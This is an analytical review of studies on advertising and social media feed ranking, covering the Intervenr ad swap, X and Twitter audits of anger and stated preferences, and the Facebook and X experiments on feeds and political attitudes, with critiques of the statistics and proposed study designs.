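The researchers fitted a model to the single-advertisement ratings from both surveys. The model included the study phase, whose advertisement was being rated, whether the participant had seen it, whether it showed people, and the participant's demographics. The phase had a significant effect only on recognition, not on interest or representation.

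That doesn't refute the claim, because the model assumed that any change between the phases was the same for both kinds of advertisement. Acclimatisation means that ratings of the partner's advertisements rise relative to ratings of one's own. To test it, the model needed a term for the interaction between phase and owner:

interaction = (change for partner's advertisements) − (change for own advertisements)

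The model had no such term. Lam and colleagues based their claim on a follow-up comparison of averages, for which they reported no test statistic or p-value.

#### Seen and unseen advertisements

The paper's appendix reports that ratings of seen advertisements fell between the midpoint and final surveys, while ratings of unseen ones stayed about the same. The fall is weak evidence against acclimatisation, because every seen advertisement in the midpoint survey was the participant's own and every seen one in the final survey was the partner's. It therefore mostly repeats the main result of the swap.

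A more useful comparison would be between the final survey's ratings of the partner's advertisements that a participant had seen and those they hadn't. If seeing particular advertisements makes people like them, the seen ones should score higher. The researchers collected both sets of ratings, but they reported the partner's unseen advertisements together with the participant's own unseen ones. Participants slightly preferred this combined group to the seen advertisements, perhaps only because it included their own.

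#### How large the rise was

Lam and colleagues write that the percentage increases amount to more than one point on the seven-point scale, but the arithmetic doesn't support this. Their average for interest in partners' advertisements is 2.93. A rise of 16.9% is 0.50 points if that was the average before the swap, or 0.42 points if it was the average afterwards. For 16.9% to exceed one point, the starting average would have to be above 5.9, far higher than the rating people gave their own advertisements. One of the paper's captions more accurately describes the increase as slight.

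Even half a point may be an overestimate if the researchers calculated a percentage change for each person and then averaged those percentages. For example, if one person's rating rises from 1 to 2 (+100%) and another's falls from 2 to 1 (-50%), the average change is +25%, although the average rating hasn't changed. This method would also explain why the paper describes ratings of people's own advertisements as slightly lower but reports a 2.0% increase for representation.

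The model's results are another reason for doubt. If interest in partners' advertisements rose by nearly half a point and interest in people's own barely changed, a single phase term should show an average shift of about 0.2 points. With about 8,500 ratings, the model should have detected a shift of that size, but it found no significant shift.

#### The researchers' own limits

Lam and colleagues acknowledge that Intervenr covers only one browser. Participants almost certainly still saw their own targeted advertisements on phones and other devices. The researchers argue that this diluted the intervention and made their estimate of acclimatisation too low.

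If exposure has an effect, dilution is a good reason to expect that more complete exposure would have a larger one. But it doesn't rule out that time or the survey itself, rather than exposure, caused the rise. Lam and colleagues also note that two weeks is short, that acclimatisation could level off or reverse, and that they relied on participants to report switching off the extension or browsing privately. Participants said they rarely or never did either.

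Another problem for the repeated-exposure theory is that people's interest in their own advertisements fell by only 1.6% after a week without them. If familiarity were the main reason people liked these advertisements, interest should have fallen more. However, one week may be too short to undo years of familiarity, and people still saw their usual advertisements on other devices.

### A follow-up with a concurrent comparison

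*Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a second sociotechnical audit run through the Intervenr website, this time of the feeds on X in late 2023. After a week of observation, the study's extension restricted a random half of participants to the ranked feed and the rest to the chronological one. The two groups swapped feeds a week later. The analysis covers 243 people.

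At any moment, some participants had the ranked feed and others had the chronological one, so a big news story or a second survey would affect both groups. In the system half of the audit, 0.94% of tweets in the ranked feed linked to news, compared with 3.26% in the chronological feed. The ranked feed's news sources were also less extreme.

In the user half, satisfaction with X averaged 3.38 out of 5 after the observation week, 3.23 after the chronological feed and 3.21 after the ranked feed. Satisfaction was significantly lower under either restriction than in the first week, but did not differ significantly between the two feeds. If Wang and colleagues had followed the advertising study's design and moved everyone to the chronological feed in the second week, they would have found a significant drop and might have blamed that feed for it.

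The cause of the drop is still unclear, because nobody kept their normal access to X throughout. People may have become less satisfied over time, or they may have disliked losing the choice between feeds. In the first week, 43% had seen tweets from both.

### A stronger version of the swap

To fix the advertising study, researchers could keep the swap and add people who never receive a partner's advertisements. After one week of observation, chance would assign each participant to one of three groups for the next four weeks:

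| Group | Advertisements in weeks 2 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Swapped | The partner's, inserted by the extension |
| Shuffled | The participant's own from earlier days, inserted at random |
| Never swapped | The participant's own, left alone |

Comparing the shuffled and never-swapped groups would show how much it matters that an advertisement suits the page and the moment. Any difference between the swapped and shuffled groups would come mainly from whose advertisements people saw, since the extension interferes with both groups' pages in the same way.

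Everyone would have a partner, including people who never received that partner's advertisements while browsing. All three groups would rate their own and their partner's advertisements every week, always in the same proportions. The effect of exposure is then

acclimatisation = (change in ratings of partner's advertisements, swapped group) − (the same change, never-swapped group)

Suppose interest in the partner's advertisements rises from 2.5 to 2.9 in the swapped group and from 2.5 to 2.8 in the never-swapped group. With the original design, the researchers would have reported a gain of 0.4 points, but only 0.1 of it came from exposure. They could also compare the swapped group's change with the shuffled group's, in case the interference itself affects ratings.

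The server should also hold back a random fifth of each partner's advertisements, and the surveys should include some of them. If people in the swapped group come to like the partner's advertisements they have seen but not those held back, they are getting used to particular advertisements. If their ratings of both rise by the same amount, they are getting used to the kind of advertisement their partner receives. A last survey two weeks after everyone has returned to their own advertisements would show whether the change persists.

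The study would have to be larger. Ratings of partners' advertisements had a standard deviation of 1.36 across people. If one person's ratings in two surveys have a correlation of 0.5, about 165 people would need to finish in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.42 points. At the original study's completion rate, the researchers would have to set up the software for roughly 800 people, and for more if a longer study has a higher dropout rate. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times as many people. The researchers should report intention-to-treat effects and compare how many people leave each group, because a week of irrelevant advertisements could cause the people who dislike them most to quit.

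### Newer experiments on advertising

Several later projects have the concurrent control group that the swap lacked, though none tests whether people get used to somebody else's advertisements. *An Experimental Infrastructure to Investigate the Impact of Online Tracking* (Acquisti and Cheyre, 2025) describes the software for the experiment closest to the design above. Over three months, the experiment randomly assigns people to an ad blocker, an anti-tracking tool or the ordinary web. People with the anti-tracking tool still see advertisements, but these are chosen to match the content of the page. Comparing them with the ordinary group isolates the effect of personalisation without showing people advertisements unrelated to what they are reading.

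The researchers plan to have 400 people per group. The treatment covers browsers on phones and computers, though presumably not advertisements inside apps. Monthly surveys ask about attitudes to advertising, so they could show whether people warm to untargeted advertisements over three months more than the other groups do. In August 2026, Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo (2026) registered one analysis of the data, *Advertising and the Cost of Search*, on whether advertisements help people find what they want to buy or distract them from it. They had not yet reported results.

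*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,810 people on Facebook, using an extension that either hid nearly all advertisements or replaced the narrowly targeted ones. Another field experiment, *Experience and the Demand for Ad Personalization*, ran from February to April 2026. It began with a week of passive tracking, as Intervenr did, and its main outcomes include people's preference for personalised advertising.

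Researchers have needed the platform's help to run much longer experiments. Facebook kept advertisements out of the news feeds of a random group of users for years. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, measured how much 53,083 users valued Facebook and found no significant difference between those who got advertisements and those who didn't. Users may never have minded the advertisements much, or they may have got used to them.

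## What people engage with and what they say they want

Participants in the advertising swap clicked so rarely that the researchers had to rely on surveys. People interact with a social media feed far more often, and the platform uses those interactions to choose the next posts. Researchers can therefore compare the posts a system picks for engagement with the posts people say they want, as Milli and colleagues did in their Twitter audit.

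### Rating twenty tweets

The study's browser extension covered the Twitter page while it collected the first ten tweets of the ranked feed, so participants couldn't read them in advance. On average, two or three of those ten were also among the ten newest tweets from followed accounts. Participants then took a survey of about half an hour, with questions about every tweet. Each person could take part up to four times in two weeks, and the 806 participants completed 1,730 surveys.

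When asked if they wanted to see tweets like each one, participants could answer yes, indifferent or no. The survey also asked whether the author was expressing hostility towards the opposite political side from the author's own, so a tweet could count as hostile whichever side the reader was on. The ranked feed differed from the time-ordered feed as follows:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
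| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards the other side | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Stated preference | +0.06 SD |
| Stated preference, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

The SDs here describe how much participants' average scores differ. Individual tweets vary more than these averages, so the raw percentages give a better idea of what a reader would notice. Tweet authors expressed at least slight anger in 26% of the ranked tweets and 18% of the time-ordered ones. Participants wanted to see tweets like 65% of the ranked ones and 63% of the time-ordered ones. For political tweets, the figures were 56% and 60%, and participants rejected 22% of the ranked ones and 16% of the time-ordered ones outright.

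Readers felt more of all four emotions that the survey covered, including happiness and anger, with the ranked feed than with the plain one. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms choose ranking algorithms partly by whether people come back.

Anger may not be the only reason participants disliked the political tweets. About 77% of the sample leaned left. Milli and colleagues found that right-leaning tweets made up 8% of the political tweets in these participants' time-ordered feeds and 16% in their ranked feeds. For right-leaning participants, left-leaning tweets made up 21% in both. Some participants may have objected to the other side's opinions more than to the tone, and a sample with more Republicans might have given a different average.

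The ranking may also have reflected more than predicted engagement. Tweets by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds, about 8% of all places, and 151 times in the time-ordered ones. No other account gained as many as 150 places. The news site Platformer reported during the study that Twitter had added code to boost Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. The audit is sound evidence about the feed Twitter delivered in February 2023, but slightly weaker evidence about engagement ranking in general.

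### A feed made from survey answers

In an analysis they had not registered in advance, Milli and colleagues used the answers to build a third feed. They gave each tweet 1 point for a yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for a no. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets from each participant's pool of about twenty, breaking ties at random.

A smaller, invented example shows how this works. A Democrat rates six tweets, and the new feed has room for three:

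| Tweet | Came from | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photos | Time-ordered feed | Yes | 1 |
| A news agency's headline | Time-ordered feed | Indifferent | 0 |
| A shop's discount offer | Time-ordered feed | Indifferent | 0 |
| A football clip | Ranked feed | Yes | 1 |
| A Democrat insulting Republicans | Ranked feed | Yes | 1 |
| A Republican insulting Democrats | Ranked feed | No | −1 |

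The new feed contains the photos, the football and the insult to Republicans. Its average score is 1, while the original feeds each average 0.33.

The same answers are used to select the three tweets and to grade the result, so no other choice of three could have scored higher. A high score for stated preference therefore isn't evidence that people would like such a feed. Some answers will also be whims that the person wouldn't repeat the next day. A fair test would use someone's answers on Monday to predict which of Tuesday's tweets they want, and then ask them about those tweets.

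The results for other measures are more informative, because those measures played no part in the scoring. The stated-preference feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets than Twitter's ranked feed.

But nearly all of the fall in hostility came from tweets that attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The Democrat in the example rejects the insult to Democrats and asks for more of the insult to Republicans, so the ranking removes the first and keeps the second. The new feed also contained fewer tweets from the other side overall. Its effect on how readers felt about the two parties did not differ significantly from the ranked feed's.

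By contrast, Agan and colleagues had earlier found that engagement ranking on Facebook favoured posts from people of the user's own race or religion, and that ranking by stated preferences reduced this. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty is partly deliberate. People may see favouring their own race as a bias to resist but still endorse favouring their own party.

Changing how ties were broken avoided much of the problem. Participants said yes to about 64% of the tweets, so in a typical pool of 20, about 13 would tie for ten places, and the original method chose among them at random. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell sharply and readers saw no more of their own side than before. If the Democrat in the example had also said yes to the news headline, four tweets would have tied for three places, and the insult to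 Republicans would have been left out. A platform that broke ties this way would still follow users' answers, but it would add its own preference for tweets without hostility.

The pool of tweets was also very small. A platform chooses from thousands of posts and might find civil ones from the other side that the reader would welcome. About half of the tweets in this pool were included because Twitter expected people to engage with them.

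### Comparing people's values with their feeds

Nobody can rate every post in their feed, so Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their general values and used software to look for the same values in posts. Their study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and political party.

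The survey covered 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition and achievement. A browser extension collected each person's ranked feed and an inventory of posts from the accounts they followed. The researchers trained a language model on human ratings to label the values each post expressed. For each value, a statistical model estimated whether posts expressing it were more or less likely than others to get from the inventory into the ranked feed.

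The researchers then compared rankings. An invented case with only four values shows the method:

| Value | Importance to the person | Frequency in the inventory | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1st | 2nd | 2nd |
| Tolerance | 2nd | 1st | 4th |
| Novelty | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd |
| Tradition | 4th | 4th | 1st |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two such columns agree. It is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is reversed:

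correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

For importance and inventory, the squared differences add up to 2, and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. For importance and amplification, they add up to 14, and the correlation is 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. This person follows accounts that suit their values, but the ranking tends to amplify posts from those accounts that express the values they consider less important.

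The real correlations with people's values had the same signs but were much smaller, averaging 0.30 for the inventory and −0.15 for amplification. X's ranking gave the largest boost to what Schwartz calls conservation (tradition, security and obeying rules). It demoted posts about caring, dependability and concern for others.

The posts that the ranking started from suited people's values fairly well, and the ranking shifted the selection slightly away from those values. A negative correlation for amplification therefore doesn't mean that the ranked feed as a whole contradicted them. The analysis covers only posts from accounts people followed, although X's ranked feed also includes many from accounts they didn't follow.

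The results differed by party:

| Average correlation with the user's values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification, main study | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Amplification, replication | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| What users thought X amplified | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues' preregistered replication confirmed the mismatch for Democrats. For Republicans, both estimates were close to zero and their signs differed, so the evidence doesn't show that X's ranking worked for or against their values. Members of both parties thought the ranking suited them better than it did.

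This gap could arise even if X treated both parties the same. Epstein and colleagues report one amplification figure for each value. If they compared all users with the same figures, Democrats would score lower because X promoted tradition and security to everyone, and Democrats tend to rank those values lower than Republicans do.

### Angry replies

Epstein and colleagues propose that replies caused the mismatch. Over 24 hours, the posts that participants liked and reposted mostly fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted much less well, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that conflicted with their values. According to X's 2023 documentation, the system gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with a post could therefore cause the system to show them more posts like it, which provoke more replies.

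This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The analysis of participants' own behaviour uses 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65 replies across both parties. Epstein and colleagues say researchers still need to test the mechanism in an experiment with many more participants. Even without that experiment, they could estimate amplification separately for people who reply often and people who rarely do. If replies drive the mismatch, it should be larger in the first group.

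Other people's behaviour could also explain it. Likes, reposts and replies from all X users matched participants' values less well than participants' own likes and reposts did, and matched Republicans' values better than Democrats'. Since recommendation systems learn from many users, a Democrat who never replies to anyone could still be shown posts that rank highly because other people argued in the replies. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein told 404 Media that there may be more right-wing content on X, or that Democrats may react differently to posts they dislike, but declined to guess which.

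Likes and reposts made up over 90% of the engagement the paper recorded, and both went mainly to posts that matched people's values. The paper therefore doesn't support the claim in Stanford HAI's coverage, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), that disagreeing with a post makes users more likely to engage with it than agreeing does.

The day after the paper appeared, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said its description of replies was "no longer true". According to Bier, the model's reply predictions had been the largest cause of ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger), and X knew that people who replied angrily were shown more of it. In July 2026 the company had multiplied the effect of the reply prediction by 15 for posts by friends, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

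If the boost multiplies the reply weight of 5 in X's published code, a friend's post with a 1% chance of a reply would gain 0.75 points instead of 0.05. It would outscore a stranger's infuriating post with a 10% chance of a reply, which would gain 0.50.

Bier, who has inside knowledge, confirms that angry replies brought people more of the same content. This supports part of the explanation, but it doesn't confirm that the effect caused the mismatch with people's values or the gap between the parties. His statement also means that the 2024 measurements shouldn't be cited as a description of X today.

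It is unclear whether the change fixed the problem, because Bier published no data and didn't say how X measures ragebait. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes the statement and adds that the writer's own feed suggests otherwise, though one feed is only anecdotal evidence.

How the boost for friends' posts affects the mismatch that Epstein and colleagues measured depends on what X means by a friend. They studied only posts from accounts that people follow. If every followed account counts as a friend, all of those posts get the boost, and replies now matter more in ranking them. People could see less ragebait from strangers while the mismatch among followed accounts gets worse. If friends are people who follow each other, the boost would instead favour friends' posts over those from politicians and news outlets. Repeating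 the audit would show which has happened.

### Should a feed follow behaviour or answers?

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more than survey answers, because people can give an answer without acting on it and can use it to describe the person they would like to be. On this view, someone who says they don't want to see political insults but reads every one has shown that they do want them. Twitter's own experiments found that the ranked feed kept people on the platform for longer, which by the same reasoning suggests that they prefer it.

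Another objection to the values survey is that it didn't ask about feeds. A nurse may rank caring above everything else and still open X for jokes and football, so a feed that matched the nurse's values perfectly could be a bad feed.

Critics of engagement ranking argue that much online behaviour is quick and automatic, and that people would not repeat it after a moment's thought. They also argue that an angry reply does not reliably show that someone wants more of the same content. One participant in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* described liking a single conspiracy post and then being shown many more.

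The results from X don't fit either position neatly. People's likes and reposts agreed with their stated values, so their answers weren't just self-flattering, and much of their engagement wasn't just impulsive. Of the actions Epstein and colleagues recorded, only replies diverged from those values. They didn't analyse lingering or clicking, which critics consider the most impulsive behaviour.

An earlier experiment, *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but afterwards they felt that their time had been less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again.

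Behaviour doesn't give a single measure of what people want, because a person's next click and their decision to return next month can conflict. In the experiment, people only said whether they planned to return. Platforms might have better evidence, since they can observe who does. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using item-level surveys in ranking can improve user retention. If so, people's behaviour over months supports what they say in surveys. But outsiders can't check the experiments behind this consensus.

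### Curating a feed for somebody else

Two studies from 2026 asked people to put their stated preferences into practice. The persona study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, began with a survey of Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants scrolled through eight posts for one minute, engaging as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them significantly more.

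In follow-up interviews, twenty people each chose one of three fictional users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative), described the values that should guide that person's feed, and arranged up to 15 real Facebook posts to reflect those values. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their total engagement on Facebook.

The curated feeds resembled the engagement feed less than random selections did, so participants must have moved popular posts down or removed them. The top posts in the curated feeds came from more trustworthy sources, and most participants found their own feed more satisfying than the engagement feed.

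These results show that young adults can turn stated values into a ranking, but not that they would enjoy using it. The researchers chose fictional users so that participants wouldn't try to make themselves look good, but people may choose worthier reading for a stranger than for themselves. Participants also compared a feed they had just spent time making with an unpersonalised one, which was a weaker baseline than X's ranked feed would have been.

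The sample can't show how common the gap between people's answers and their behaviour is, because the researchers excluded four people who didn't have one. All the participants arranged the same 15 posts, which the researchers had picked to include many conspiracy theories and a lot of partisan content. A different set might have produced a smaller contrast.

Four participants ended up with a feed close to the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, and one of them explained that a company's goal is to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed, but they didn't know which news sources were reliable and chose attention-grabbing posts by mistake. This is a problem for ranking by stated preferences, because people can sincerely want accurate news and still fail to recognise it.

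The curated feeds also mixed political views about as much as the engagement feed did, whereas Milli's stated-preference feed contained fewer tweets from the other side. The difference between the tasks may explain this. Participants in the persona study planned a whole feed, and many named balance as a goal, including one who put Fox News next to CNN. Milli's participants judged one tweet at a time, so they couldn't choose a balanced mix. A person could reject every opposing tweet they were shown and still object to a feed that contained none.

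### Ranking posts by values

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people rerank their own X feeds. A language model, GPT-4o, scored every post from 0 to 6 on each of Schwartz's 19 values. Each value also had a weight between −1 and 1 for how much the user wanted to see it:

score = Σ (weight of value × strength of value in the post)

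X calculates its own score in the same way, but multiplies its weights by predicted actions. Suppose you set caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and power to −1, and leave the rest at 0. A post about volunteering that scores 5 for caring gets 5 points. A colleague's news of a promotion, with 6 for achievement and 1 for caring, gets 3 + 1 = 4. A boastful post by a chief executive, with 6 for achievement and 5 for power, gets 3 − 5 = −2 and moves down the feed.

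In the first experiment, 141 people completed a 57-question survey of their values. The researchers then reranked each person's posts by one of that person's most important values. They showed the top 20 beside X's top 20, with neither feed labelled, and asked which contained more of the value. Participants chose correctly in 76% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy ranged from 100% for power, which only four people were tested on, to 47% for avoiding upsetting others.

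In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved only one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who moved more than one. Combinations of values are apparently harder to recognise in a feed than single values.

The experiments show that the software does roughly what users ask of it, but not whether users like the result. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could identify the reranked feed, and paid a bonus for getting all four trials right. They didn't ask which feed people would rather read.

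They also measured how closely people's slider settings followed their values. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the average correlation between the settings and the survey of personal values was 0.39. People's feed preferences are therefore related to their personal values but far from identical to them, so users might choose some of the mismatch that Epstein and colleagues found in the audit of X.

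The order of posts in the reranked feeds was almost unrelated to X's order. The average Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.06. Ignoring ties, this means two posts appeared in the same order in both feeds about 53% of the time. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. That goes a little too far, because all the posts came from X's ranked feed. X had already filtered out most of the posts it could have shown, and that filtering may have matched users' values well or badly.

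Even a popular feed of this kind could have drawbacks. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds in which everything agrees with the user's values would be "a very scary and dark reality", but speculated that many people care about seeing a variety of content. The persona study somewhat supports this idea, but Milli's stated-preference feed is a reason to doubt it.

A more direct test of the dispute would have people use both feeds. Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the platform's ranking for a month and then a ranking based on their own stated preferences, while the other half did the reverse. Everyone would then choose one feed to keep, and researchers would record whether they were still using it three months later. If people praised the stated-preference feed and then abandoned it, the economists' suspicion of survey answers would look justified. If they kept it despite spending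 less time on it each day, time spent would be a poor guide to what they wanted.

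## Why feed experiments disagree about political attitudes

Researchers have run large experiments that assign people to a ranked or a chronological feed, but they measured political attitudes rather than which feed people would keep. The two best-known experiments appear to conflict. Taking Facebook and Instagram users off the ranked feed in 2020 had no measurable effect on their political attitudes, while putting X users on that platform's ranked feed in 2023 made their opinions on policy and current events more conservative.

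### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the earlier experiment, which academics ran with Meta, which owns both platforms. According to ABS-CBN News' *Facebook's algorithm doesn't alter people's beliefs*, they recruited around 40,000 volunteers through invitations in people's feeds. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the presidential election, a random group got the newest posts first while the rest kept the normal ranked feed. Iyer (2023) explains in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the researchers expected the chronological feed to reduce polarisation, but also to reduce people's knowledge of the campaign and participation in it.

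The chronological feed cut time on the platforms by about a fifth. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that the ranked group spent 73% more time each day than the average American user, and the chronological group 37% more (1.37 / 1.73 ≈ 0.79). People spent some of the time this freed on competitors such as TikTok and YouTube.

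The content also changed:

| Type of content | Average share of Facebook feeds | Change with chronological feed | Average share of Instagram feeds | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15.2% | 5.3% | +4.8% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +68.8% | 1.3% | +22.1% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | 1.6% | No decrease |

The changes are relative, so untrustworthy content on Facebook rose from about 2.6% of the feed to about 4.4%. Part of the reason may be how people use Facebook. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* points out that people join groups and follow pages on the assumption that Facebook will hide most of the posts. A chronological feed shows them every post and doesn't limit how much they see from accounts that post all day.

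After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in affective polarisation, issue polarisation (the gap between the two sides' positions on issues), political knowledge or turnout. One reason may be that the political balance of people's feeds barely changed. By Iyer's figures, the share of the Facebook feed from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%, but the share from the other side also fell, from 20.7% to 18.7%. With either feed, people saw about 2.6 posts from their own side for every post from the other.

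However, two experiments from the same project made more targeted changes and also found no detectable effect on attitudes. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut like-minded content by about a third in an experiment with 23,377 users, and none of eight attitude measures changed detectably. According to AdNews' *STUDY* (2026), Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues cut content from untrustworthy sources by about 70% among more than 15,000 users over three months. This did not measurably change belief in false claims, trust in mainstream media or polarisation, even among people who had previously seen the most misinformation.

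### Meta's emergency changes

During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking, known as "break-glass" measures, to limit misinformation about the election. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) object that the control group's feed therefore contained unusually little misinformation. Readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation.

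The public knows little about most of the measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's “Break Glass” Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. Some demoted posts in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that they contained hate speech or incitement. Others demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud, or publishers with low quality ratings. Meta switched off the keyword measure on 30 November and the hate-speech measures in early December, so the control group's ranking changed more than once before the experiment ended.

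Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate how much the changes mattered. Around the election, untrustworthy sources' share of all news views on Facebook fell by about 24%. In the experiment, the ranked feed had 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. The table shows the same gap as a 68.8% increase because it uses the ranked feed as the baseline.

Combining the two figures gives a very rough estimate of what Facebook's normal ranking would have shown. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in a chronological feed, a ranked feed of the same length had 59. If the emergency changes had removed 24% of such posts throughout the experiment, the normal ranking would have shown 59 / 0.76, or about 78. If the changes applied only from election day, 3 November, they covered a little over half of the experiment, and the figure would be about 68. The normal ranking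 would still have shown less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, but by about 22 to 32% rather than 41%.

This estimate could be too high or too low. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sites rated poorly for accuracy, whereas Guess and colleagues counted posts by repeat offenders. A surge of election rumours may also have hidden part of the effect of Meta's changes.

The effect on the attitude results is harder to work out. Reducing misinformation in the ranked feed made the two feeds more different, which should have made an effect on beliefs easier to detect. But the measures against hate speech probably made the feeds more alike, because the ranked feed was less civil. People might have benefited more from leaving the ranked feed if Facebook had been using its ordinary ranking.

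According to Jackson, the study's authors stood by their process and results, and pointed out they had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their article also acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, since assignment was random and the comparison is valid for the rankings Facebook used that autumn, but a weaker defence of the article, because readers needed to know that those rankings were unusual. The dispute has continued, and *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the project's original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

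### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Unlike Guess and colleagues, who tested only the effect of leaving a ranked feed, Gauthier and colleagues also tested the effect of joining one. They recruited active American users of X through YouGov in July 2023 and asked which feed each person already used. Of these users, 76% were on the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological feed.

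The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds with equal probability. They paid participants $2.50 for staying on that feed and answering a second survey about seven weeks later, which 4,965 people did. They analysed the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed separately from the 3,759 who had started on the ranked one, so they had, in effect, one experiment on switching the algorithm on and another on switching it off.

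| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed ranked | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Calls investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follows conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

All the differences between the first two columns are statistically significant, but none between the last two are. The first row shows an average score, not a percentage of people. Possible scores mostly go up in steps of a third, depending on how many of a person's priorities are issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration, inflation and crime. The rise of 4.7 percentage points is equivalent to about one person in seven moving up one step.

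Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current news into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If opinions followed a bell curve, the average person who switched it on would be more conservative than about 55% of those who kept the chronological feed. Neither switching it on nor switching it off had a significant effect on partisanship or affective polarisation.

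The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test this reliably.

### Comparing the two effects

A significant effect in one group and an insignificant one in another don't prove that the effects differ, because one result may fall just inside the usual threshold and the other just outside. The right test asks whether switching off undoes what switching on does. If it does, the two effects on the index should add up to zero:

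effect of switching on + effect of switching off = 0

Gauthier and colleagues describe this test in their methods and report the result in the supplement, but the main article gives enough information to approximate it. Switching on moved the index by +0.124 SD and switching off by +0.017 SD, a sum of 0.141. The P values imply standard errors (the typical size of the chance error) of about 0.043 and 0.023. Because the two effects come from different people, the standard error of the sum is √(0.043² + 0.023²), or about 0.049. The sum is nearly three times its standard error, which would happen by chance less than once in 200 experiments.

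The difference is therefore probably real for the index. A lack of data on switching off can't explain it, since that group was three times as large. The evidence from single questions is weaker. For the question about the Trump investigations, the effects were +5.5 and −1.0 points. The same calculation gives a sum of 4.5 with a standard error of about 2.7, so the difference could be due to chance.

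The test shows that the two groups responded differently but not why, because the experiment randomised who switched feeds but not which feed they started on. People on the chronological feed had actively chosen it. They were slightly older and more often white and college-educated, and they used X more and relied on it more for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such traits, and the results held. They also used the traits to predict which feed each person would have started on, and found that the effect did not depend on the prediction.

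These checks cover only what the survey measured. For example, people who change a default setting may care more about controlling what they read and react more strongly when they lose that control. Gauthier and colleagues accept that such differences could explain part of the result.

### How the feeds could have changed opinions

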